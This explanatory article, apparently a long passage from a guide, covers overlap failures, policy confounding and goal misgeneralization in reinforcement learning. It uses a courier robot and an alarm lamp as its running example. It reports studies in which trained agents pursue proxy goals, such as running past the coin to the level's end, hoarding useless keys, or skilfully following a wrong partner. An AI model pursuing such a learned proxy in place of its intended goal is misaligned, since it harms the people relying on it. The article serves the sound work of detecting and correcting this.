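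The main theorem limits how far the averages of the features can differ between the two sources. For η = 0.1, equal numbers of cases from both sources and independent on/off features, the average difference can be at most 13 percentage points with 100 features and 1.3 points with 10,000. Strong correlation among the features loosens the limit, so it is much looser for 10,000 pixels in a camera image, where neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, than for 10,000 independent features. A single feature can break strict overlap. If temperatures follow a normal distribution in both places, strict overlap holds only if the two distributions are identical, because otherwise some extreme temperatures are vastly more likely in one place than in the other.

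The robot needs only half of this condition, which is that everything that happens in the building should have a reasonable probability in training. Training may also include things that never happen in the building. D'Amour and colleagues say that many of their results can be adapted to such one-sided conditions, so the problem remains.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adjusting for more characteristics in an observational study usually makes it more plausible that no common cause of treatment and outcome is missing, but makes overlap less plausible. An audit has much the same trade-off, because a longer list of features is less likely to omit an important one but produces more gaps.

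### Overlap only where it matters

The usual reply is that most of these gaps are irrelevant. If the right action depends on the camera image only through a few facts, such as whether there is a fire and where the exits are, only those facts need overlap. In the formal version given by D'Amour and colleagues, overlap in a summary of the characteristics is enough if the potential outcomes depend on the characteristics only through that summary.

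Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply this idea to reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of responses how to score a language model's output. Ordinary positivity would require every possible prompt and pair of responses to have a positive probability in the data, and no collection of texts comes close. They assume instead that the reward a person assigns depends on the text only through certain latent features, which the data do not record directly. Examples are topic, tone and factual correctness. This assumption is latent sufficiency. Latent positivity then requires

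0 < P(Z₀ = z₀, Z₁ = z₁, Z₂ = z₂) < 1

for every combination of values, where Z₀ stands for the latent features of the prompt, and Z₁ and Z₂ for those of the two responses. If both conditions hold, along with consistency and the absence of hidden common causes, the expected preference between two new responses equals the average preference among training examples with the same latent features.

Latent positivity is a weaker assumption than positivity for whole texts, but it can still fail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of answers that are both complete and succinct, which are rare because complete answers are usually long. In their experiments, reward models became less accurate on unusual combinations as the correlation between two features in the training data grew stronger.

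In the robot's table, the cell for fires at night is empty. If the time of day makes no difference to what the robot should do in a fire, the 400 daytime episodes with smoke and a lit lamp also show what it should do at night. But nothing in the log supports that assumption, and it is false if the caretaker locks the side exits at six. Even if the time makes no difference to what the robot should do, the trained network may still respond to the clock.

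*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) illustrates a further complication with text, using the question of whether polite emails get faster replies. To compare otherwise similar emails, a researcher might adjust for the entire text of each one, which contains the topic and everything else that could matter. But the text also determines whether the email is polite, so the propensity score is always 0 or 1 and overlap seems to fail for every email.

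Their solution is to split the text, in theory, into the part that reflects only politeness and the parts that other properties, such as topic, also influence, and to adjust only for the latter. Overlap then requires only that an email on the same topic and at the same writing level could have been either polite or rude. In practice, the researcher trains a language model to predict each email's reply time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjusts for those two predictions alone. If the predictions are accurate, a propensity score based on them can then reveal a real violation of overlap.

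The robot's camera images can also make overlap appear to fail when it holds. Any image that includes the lamp shows whether it is on, so a propensity check on whole images would report a violation even if the lamp had been on in half of all episodes. The engineers should leave out the lamp's pixels and check whether the rest of the scene could have occurred with the lamp in its other state. If the lamp was never on in training, no choice of representation removes the violation.

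### Inputs that stop varying during training

A feature can look well covered in counts over the whole log and still have been constant for most of training, because the agent stopped going where it varies. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how this happens in three small grid worlds. In one, Diversion, the agent observes eight bits, of which the first seven give its column and the last gives its row. While exploring, it visits both the top and the bottom row. The best route runs along the top row, and once the agent settles on it, the last bit stays constant. The researchers then placed a diversion sign on this route, which forced the agent into the bottom row.

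Inputs can also become correlated when an agent settles on a route. In the Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward of +1 and which gives −1. The agent can remember the signal, but after a while it always takes one path for green and another for purple, so it can choose the goal from its location alone. For the test, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. In the third world, Key2Door, the agent can likewise infer from its location whether it already has the key.

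Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Suppose an agent's decisions use only some of the available features. Policy confounding occurs if the reward or next situation that follows given values of those features depends on whether the agent reached those values by following its policy or somebody set them from outside. For example, an agent that reaches the green goal on its usual routes always gets +1. If someone put it there, it would get +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

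Agents trained with PPO, a method that learns only from the current policy's own episodes, at first improved in both the original and the altered worlds, but their scores in the altered worlds fell as they settled on a route. DQN, which learns from a store of earlier experience, still performed optimally in both versions long after it had found the best route. With a store of 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, its score in the altered maze fell too. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze and in Diversion, but in Key2Door added randomness was not enough.

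They also tested how the PPO agents used the signal by swapping green for purple in the agent's memory and comparing the action probabilities. After 10,000 training steps, the swap changed the probabilities greatly near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it changed them only at the start of the maze.

An input that settles at 0 leaves its own weight unchanged, so that loss of dependence must have another cause, such as weight decay or further training of parameters that all inputs share. The audit should count values separately for each stretch of training, especially the last. If the method uses a store of past experience, the engineers should count the values in the store.

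In *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), one common ingredient of these training methods turns out to reduce the problem. Methods like PPO adjust the probability of an action according to how well it turned out. One possible measure is the Q-value, the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Another is the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the situation. If that average takes account only of some features, Φ(s), the advantage equals

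A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this state and action among all cases with the same values of those features, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other cases. The factor in front is smaller for more common cases.

Suau calculates the advantages for the last cell before the door in Key2Door, assuming that the agent considers only its location. If the agent acts at random, it has the key on 83% of its visits to this cell, and going on to the door has an advantage of 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. If the agent picks the best action 90% of the time, it has the key on 99.9% of visits, and the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. The Q-values are 1 with the key and 0 without it under both policies. So with advantages, going to the door with the key soon has almost no effect on the network, while the rare visit without the key has a large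 effect.

In the same three worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most PPO software does, removed this benefit. Suau suspects that this is why PPO did badly in the earlier experiments even though it used advantages. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in two of the worlds but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

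All three worlds are tiny and were built to expose the problem, so the results are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. Suau and colleagues do cite earlier reports, though, of game-playing agents that used background clouds or the game's timer as cues for what to do next. The advantage function also works only by giving more weight to rare cases, so it can't help if the lamp was never on in training.

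### Features that nobody named

All of these checks require a set of features, which either a person names or a model computes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider it implausible that anyone could list every feature that affects people's preferences and label each text for all of them. A model that discovers the features may pick up something that merely accompanies the real cause, such as a response's length. Training also does little to make a network represent anything that never varied in the training inputs, so the lamp could be missing from the learned features that the engineers check for gaps.

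A classifier on raw camera images can detect differences that nobody thought of, but only if they occur in the building's recordings. If the building has a fire about once in ten years, three months of recordings have roughly a 2.5% chance of including one. Incident reports from other buildings would probably add more to the list of features than another three months of video.

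## Changing the input and testing the trained policy

Once an audit has found a value missing from training, such as a lit lamp, engineers can set the input to that value and keep the rest of the situation the same. They then compare the trained policy's actions, the reward it earns and the goal it appears to pursue with those from an ordinary run.

### What to compare

The cheapest version doesn't need a simulator. The engineers take observations from the training log, change the lamp's value from 0 to 1, and run the policy on both versions. For each observation x, the distance between the two sets of action probabilities is

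D(x) = ½ Σ |π(a | x, 1) − π(a | x, 0)|, summed over the actions a.

D is 0 if the lamp makes no difference and 1 if the two sets have no action in common. In the small model that chooses between going forward and stopping, the probability of going forward fell from 0.98 to 0.73 under one coding of the lamp, so D = 0.25. Suau and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they swapped green for purple in an agent's memory.

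Small differences at single steps add up. If D is 0.01 at every step, the robot takes at least one different action in about 87% of 200-step episodes, even if the two runs share their random draws as much as possible. A different action can lead into a different corridor, and from then on the observations differ too. So the engineers also run complete episodes in pairs. Both runs start from the same state with the same random seed, one with the lamp off and one with it on, and the engineers let them diverge.

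A change in action is not by itself an error. In a fire, Evacuate is right to act very differently when the lamp comes on, while Deliver, which has D = 0 everywhere, would carry its parcel into the smoke. If the lamp comes on for a routine alarm test that everyone in the building ignores, Deliver is right and Evacuate is wrong.

The engineers therefore also have to measure reward, using a reward function that is correct for the new situation. Someone has to specify what reward the robot should get when the lamp is on, because the simulator's own reward function counts only parcels and would give Deliver full reward in a fire.

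A low reward also doesn't prove that the policy is at fault, since it may have had no way of doing better. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) proposes designing such tests so that a single policy is optimal in every training and test situation. The paper's example of a test that breaks this rule uses a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. If the test changes gravity, the best action changes, but the robot can't tell this from a single observation, so a policy without memory can't be optimal under both settings. The courier robot would have the same problem if the cleaners waxed the floor. Changing the lamp satisfies the rule because the courier robot can observe the lamp.

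### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train agents on simple video games in which a program generates each level. Unless they note otherwise, they trained the agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin. During training, the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. In the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

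They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and went on to the end. Larger shares reduced it further.

The second game was a maze in which the agent looks for a piece of cheese. In training the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Compared with the 2% result in CoinRun, this is a lot of variation for a modest effect. One possible reason is that the random coins could be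 anywhere in the level, while a small region only adds places near the corner, but this is a guess because the games also differ in other ways.

In another version of the maze, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location could not serve as a cue. In the test, the agent could choose between two new objects, a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so it followed colour rather than shape. If the designers wanted it to seek lines, it learned the wrong goal, but nothing in the training reward favoured lines over yellow things.

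The last game, Keys and Chests, has no perfect proxy. The agent collects keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Both keys and chests appeared throughout training, but the ratio between them stayed constant. An audit that counted keys and chests separately could have missed this.

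### Does the agent ignore the coin?

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level will touch some coins on the way, so the share of coins it collects means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so seeing the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat.

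Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline in *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that switched at random between moving right, diagonally up-right and diagonally down-right got it 55.50% of the time.

With so many levels, the standard error of the agent's score is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, which the simple program doesn't, so it survives to run into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the whole gap. They also show the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent they had retrained to seek the coin got it in 71.70%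 of levels, only about 16 points more than the simple program, which just heads right.

The invisible coin is the better baseline because it is meant to represent an agent with the same skills and no interest in the coin. Compared with this baseline, the standard agent seems to give the coin a little weight, but far less than it gives to reaching the end.

Further tests by Langosco and colleagues don't settle the question. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. But these estimates are a poor guide to what the actor does. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent kept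 moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The agent's failure to turn back is also weaker evidence than it seems. The coin was never behind the agent in training, so the agent may lack the habit of turning back as well as the goal of reaching the coin. A better test would run the same agent twice in each level, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible, and count the levels in which its path changes. This would also show whether the coin affects the path slightly in every level or strongly in a few.

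### Single changes to Atari games

Earlier work tested trained agents by changing one element of a game at a time. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so they could control its parts. The player moves along a grid of line segments and earns points the first time it covers each one. An episode ends when one of five enemies touches the player. The agents used a version of DQN. The unaltered game always began the same way.

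Before each episode, the researchers removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already covered, or changed where the player started. Each episode therefore began in a state that the agent could not have met in training. In one example, marking a single segment as covered cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent closer to finishing the level. With covered segments or a new starting place, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment. It also consistently overestimated its future reward.

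A lower score could just mean that the altered game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each altered version. These agents reached 94% of the ordinary score with an added segment, 90% with new starting places, 77% with covered segments and 74% with a shifted enemy, so good scores were possible in all four cases. But with enemies removed, the agent trained on that version reached only 14%, so a low score by the original agent there is hard to interpret.

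Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, dealt with difficulty differently, using changes that mostly made the games easier. HackAtari, their collection of altered Atari games, overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. They took agents trained for 200 million frames on only the original games and tested them on 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes for each. In a parallel study of 15 games, 128 people practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and one variation for another 15.

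The table gives average scores in the original game and the variation. IMPALA is a training method designed to run on many machines at once.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
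| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

Pong gives the clearest explanation of a drop. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so throughout training the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues explain that agents learn to return the ball by relying on the opponent's paddle. Maps that show which parts of the screen matter most to the agent highlight the ball and both paddles. They don't reveal this reliance, which shows up only when someone breaks the link between paddle and ball.

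In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, but she can also score by punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize fighting enemies over reaching the joey. Removing the monkeys made the route safe but took away a source of the agents' points. Plenty of points remained, judging by the human players' scores.

The human comparison shows that a beginner can do well in most of the variations after very little practice, but it's weaker evidence that people keep a skill that the agents lose. People went on learning while they played the variation, whereas the agents' parameters were fixed. In Pong, people also started close to the worst possible score, so they had a lot of room to improve, and the uncertainty ranges of their two scores overlap.

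The size of the effect across games is also hard to judge. The human study used 15 games in which most agents did worse and the researchers expected that people would not. On the full set of variations, every method's overall score still fell, but some individual scores rose. For instance, DQN's score in StarGunner rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stood still.

Changing a game's colours gives the most direct evidence that a policy depends on an input that never varied in training, because the rules of the game stay the same. When the colours in River Raid were changed, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, below the 1,476 scored by an agent that pressed buttons at random. A version of PPO given masks marking the objects, instead of the raw picture, fell only from 7,948 to 7,638. Agents given masks still did badly in most variations that changed how the game played.

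### Observations that could not occur

A real alarm lamp casts red light on the walls around it, so recolouring only the lamp's pixels in a recorded image produces a picture that no camera in the building would take, and the policy may respond to the mismatch. Switching the lamp on in the simulator and then rendering the scene is safer. Both Atari studies likewise changed the game's underlying state and used the game to render the image. Witty and colleagues also tested only states that the game's rules cover, because an agent isn't expected to handle random pixels.

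Any earlier frames the policy receives also have to be consistent with the change. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together. If the courier robot did too, lighting the lamp in only the newest frame would show a lamp that had just come on, and the robot might treat it differently from a lamp that had been on for a minute.

Impossible observations can help show which feature drives a policy. No real level has an invisible coin or a wall that the agent can run through, but both helped to show what the CoinRun agents were pursuing. If a building's lamp and siren share one circuit, the lamp never comes on alone. Testing the robot with only the lamp on would help to explain its behaviour, but the result should not go into an estimate of J_on, the expected reward in the building when the lamp is on.

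### Several features changed at once

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the experiment in which maze agents followed colour and not shape had changed more than those two features. The agent sees a shrunken version of the maze, and shrinking made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line.

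They built a simpler maze without these differences and trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over a yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape.

The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow line has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it from either one. An agent that uses the green grid will go to a green line but hardly respond to a red one. The training reward doesn't favour either grid, so which one an agent learns to use is arbitrary. With black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse, and an agent's preference between those two explained 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The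 rest is unexplained, and a few agents seem to have used shape after all.

The researchers had treated colour and shape as the separate features, while the network's inputs were red, green and blue. Similarly, "the lamp is on" may describe several changes in the robot's input: a brighter image, a red patch and a change in the camera's automatic exposure. The engineers can test these separately by changing one at a time, for example by using a green lamp of the same brightness.

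### A wrong goal or a loss of skill

Low reward after a change may mean that the policy is skilfully pursuing a different goal, or that it has stopped working. The two need different remedies, and the first can do more harm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was turned upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When the expert was replaced with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner skilfully around the obstacles and scored far below an agent moving at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information needed to notice the mistake.

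Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally define a model as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. The Amidar agents that stood still probably fail this test, or at least nobody has shown that they pass it. The CoinRun agents are a better example of goal misgeneralization because they still got past the obstacles.

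Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal criterion that compares how well two kinds of explanation predict the policy's path. In the first, the policy is an agent heading for some goal. In the second, it is a "device", a fixed rule that chooses each move from what is directly in front of it. If the reward is low and the agent explanation fits better, the policy has the wrong goal. In a test on scripted paths in a small grid, the probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a randomly wandering path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

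A practical substitute is to score the policy on the suspected proxy as well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which tests a different training method in similar mazes, also reports each policy's performance on ordinary levels and the reward it would have earned for the proxy goal. In that paper's version of Keys and Chests, the agent could reach at most three chests in the test levels, so carrying more than three keys was a sign that it was collecting keys for their own sake. In the same lamp-on episodes, the engineers could record how many parcels the robot delivers, its distance to the nearest exit and how long it stands still.

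Sometimes the test gives an intermediate result. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on, after which shields were useless. The agents still collected some apples, but fewer than they could have because they also kept collecting shields. A control agent trained on 200-step episodes showed how many more apples were available.

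### How many values, and how many policies

One new value may give a misleadingly good result. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model first asks for the values of the unknowns. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model coped well with one unknown and with three. With none, it asked pointless questions, such as what the value of 6 was, before answering. Someone who had tried only one and three would have passed it. (Similar tests on language models that use tools alter a cue in what the model reads.)

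The engineers need to test the robot with thermometer readings above and below 20 °C, at several distances from it. The lamp has only one new value to test, but its effect may depend on the corridor, the time of day and the load. If the engineers draw 300 lamp-on episodes at random from the situations they expect and see no failure, the failure rate in those situations could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

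If a policy is tested on enough input values, the results may show a pattern that predicts further results. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find objects of a given colour and shape. They trained 96 of these agents on one object and then on another. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and also recorded how often the agent reached neither object. They used three quarters of the pairs to calculate one score per object. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

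Shape mattered more than colour for these agents, the reverse of the earlier maze result. Both studies used mazes and PPO, so neither supports a general rule about which feature a network will follow. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features the second goal didn't have. Two policies that finished training on the same task may therefore respond differently to the same new input.

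A test result applies only to the policy that was tested, and retraining with another random seed can change it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, again varying only the seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still moved through the maze competently. If the engineers retrain the robot, they need to repeat the lamp tests, even if the new version has the same training score.

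None of these studies gives a general failure rate, and most of the examples come from researchers who set out to produce or expose the problem. Shah and colleagues point out that a great many features stay fixed during any training run, such as the absence of a pandemic for an assistant that books restaurant tables. They add that nobody has estimated what share of these features cause a wrong goal when they change. A good result with the lamp is therefore little evidence about the next input on the audit's list, which needs its own test.

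## Finding other policies that fit the training data equally well

If one robot heads for the exit in a test with the lamp on, another with an equally good training score might still keep delivering parcels. To find out, the engineers can train several policies, check that they all do equally well in training, and compare their actions with the lamp on. If two policies disagree, training did not determine what the robot does in that situation. The engineers don't need a reward function for the new situation, because they are only checking whether the policies differ, not which one is right.

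### The set of near-optimal functions

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the candidates precisely. Let F be all the functions that a given network can represent, and let L(f) be the expected loss of a function f on the training distribution, where the loss measures how wrong its answers are. The near-optimal set at level ε is

F_ε = {f in F : L(f) ≤ ε}.

When ε is close to zero, the set contains every function that performs almost perfectly on inputs like those in training. If the loss is the reward that a policy fails to earn in the simulator, and Deliver is close to the best possible courier, then Deliver and Evacuate both belong to the set.

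Engineers usually choose between models by testing them on held-out data, which are examples from the training distribution that they didn't use for training. This can expose a model that only memorized its training examples. But engineers can't use it to choose between policies in the near-optimal set, because those policies all give nearly the same outputs on held-out data. The robot's held-out episodes, for example, are more runs of the same simulator with the lamp off.

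*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the resulting error. Suppose two candidates both fit the data, either could be the right one, and they give different answers in a share d of the possible tests. Whatever a learner returns must then differ from at least one of them in at least a share d/2 of the tests. So no method that learns only from these data can guarantee an error below d/2, however many examples it gets.

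They also trained ordinary image networks on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits, in which ink hue tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from labels based on shape in 26% of cases, the same rate as for a rule based on hue.

A few counterexamples in the training data may not shrink the set of policies that fit it by much if the network is large. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men, and gave the rare groups extra weight. Their smallest network had a test error of 25.6% on its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors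 above 60%. A large network can memorize the few blond men and use gender for everybody else, so this solution and the intended one both have zero training error.

### Why agreement between random seeds is weak evidence

The easiest way to get several policies is to retrain with new random seeds. If the policies disagree at the new value, the training data don't determine what a policy does there. This happened with the bracket models whose test accuracies differed by more than 90 percentage points. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because all the runs share an architecture, a training method and a bias towards simple features, so they may keep producing policies from the same small part of the near-optimal set. Of the 512 maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained, only one was competent and strongly preferred the white gem. At that rate, a set of ten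 retrained agents would include none like it 98% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested how much variety new seeds provide, using the Waterbirds benchmark. Each image shows a bird pasted onto a background of land or water, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the original training set, 4,555 of the 4,795 images have the matching background. They removed the other 240, so that the background always matched the bird, and tested on all four combinations of bird and background.

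An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Using some labelled test images to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%. The paper's method, trained on the same labelled images and additional unlabelled ones, found a function that reached 82.4%. The near-optimal set therefore contained a much better function that the ordinary training runs had not found.

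In a smaller experiment, the training data did not determine which of three inputs to use. Separately trained networks all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three, while the functions found by Lee and colleagues' method differed in which inputs they relied on.

### Training two heads to disagree

DivDis searches for functions that fit the training data but give different answers on a set of unlabelled inputs from the situations where the model will be used. Comparing the functions only on a fixed list of inputs makes the search much smaller, because functions that give the same answers on the whole list count as one. If the list has ten inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, at most 1,024 candidates remain.

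Suppose that the robot has to decide whether to evacuate, that the lamp and siren always come on together in training, and that the engineers have recordings from a building where each can come on alone. DivDis would work as follows:

1. The network has a shared backbone, which turns an observation into features, and two heads, which are small output layers. Each head turns the features into a probability of evacuating.
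2. Both heads learn to give the right answer on the labelled training examples.
3. The network also processes the unlabelled recordings. A penalty pushes the two heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no information about the other's.
4. An optional penalty keeps the share of "evacuate" answers from each head near an expected share. Otherwise a head could satisfy the independence penalty by giving the same answer to every recording.
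5. After training, the engineers pick the recordings on which the heads differ most and ask somebody for the right answers. They keep the head that gets more of them right.

The independence penalty is the mutual information between the heads' answers y₁ and y₂,

I = Σ P(y₁, y₂) × ln[P(y₁, y₂) / (P(y₁) P(y₂))],

summed over the four pairs of answers. Suppose each combination of lamp and siren makes up a quarter of the recordings. If both heads follow the siren, they both answer "evacuate" half the time and both answer "stay" half the time, so I = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If one follows the lamp and the other follows the siren, all four pairs of answers are equally common and I = 0.

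A penalty on agreement alone would favour a second head that uses the same feature as the first but gives the opposite answer on every recording. A penalty on mutual information would not favour this head, since I is again 0.69.

The last step can require very few labels. When two heads disagree on a yes-or-no question, one label shows which of them is right on that input. In a test with pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, one label was enough to find the better head. Labelling randomly chosen inputs is less efficient, because the heads agree on many of them. Lee and colleagues prove that if the best of N heads is more accurate than the runner-up by Δ, then labels for 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ² randomly chosen inputs are enough to find it with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads whose accuracies differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels are enough for 95% confidence.

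Asking for labels where a single model is uncertain would be a poor substitute. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can be confidently wrong on exactly the inputs where the correlation fails. A robot that follows only the siren may be very confident that it should stay when the lamp comes on alone, so this method would never prompt the engineers to label that recording.

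### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues made completely correlated versions of the benchmarks Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI by removing the training examples that broke the correlation. For CelebA, they used several pairs of attributes. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "nobody" and "never" tend to appear in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

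| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA: open mouth, tied to lipstick | CelebA: attractive, tied to smiling | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary training | 7.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 39.8 |
| DivDis | 82.4 | 85.6 | 68.5 | 71.5 |

These scores from 2022 are now mostly of historical interest, but the reason the older methods failed still applies. They cannot give weight to a combination that has no training examples. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to training examples that a first network got wrong, and group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss on the worst group in the training data.

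The comparison in the table favours DivDis, because only DivDis used unlabelled images containing the missing combinations, plus 16 labels to choose a head. A fairer test on Waterbirds and CelebA gave labelled target images to two other methods as well. One added them to the training set, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on a balanced set. DivDis with 4 labels beat both methods with 128 labels, though it still had the advantage of the unlabelled images.

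DivDis did not outperform the other methods in every test. When the label was wavy hair and the tied attribute was high cheekbones, it reached 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for group DRO.

The gain was also small for a naturally occurring correlation. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737.

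All of these experiments used classifiers. With a robot, the engineers would also have to compare the heads over complete episodes, as in the lamp tests.

### What the unlabelled data must contain

DivDis needs unlabelled inputs that include the values or combinations missing from training. If the lamp and siren also come on together in every recording from the building, a head that follows the lamp and a head that follows the siren give identical answers, and the penalty can't separate them. If the lamp was always off in training, it needs to be on in some of the recordings. As in the audit, a few months of recordings would probably not include a real fire.

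In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues instead use generated images to train ensembles whose members disagree. Such images could replace missing recordings, but only if the generator can produce the right combinations.

The results also depend on the share of unlabelled inputs on which the spurious rule gives the right answer. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied this share to compare DivDis with D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains models one after another and rewards each new one for contradicting the earlier ones on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the spurious rule was right half the time, and D-BAT when it was always wrong. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.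 As expected, both methods fell to chance as the share approached 100%.

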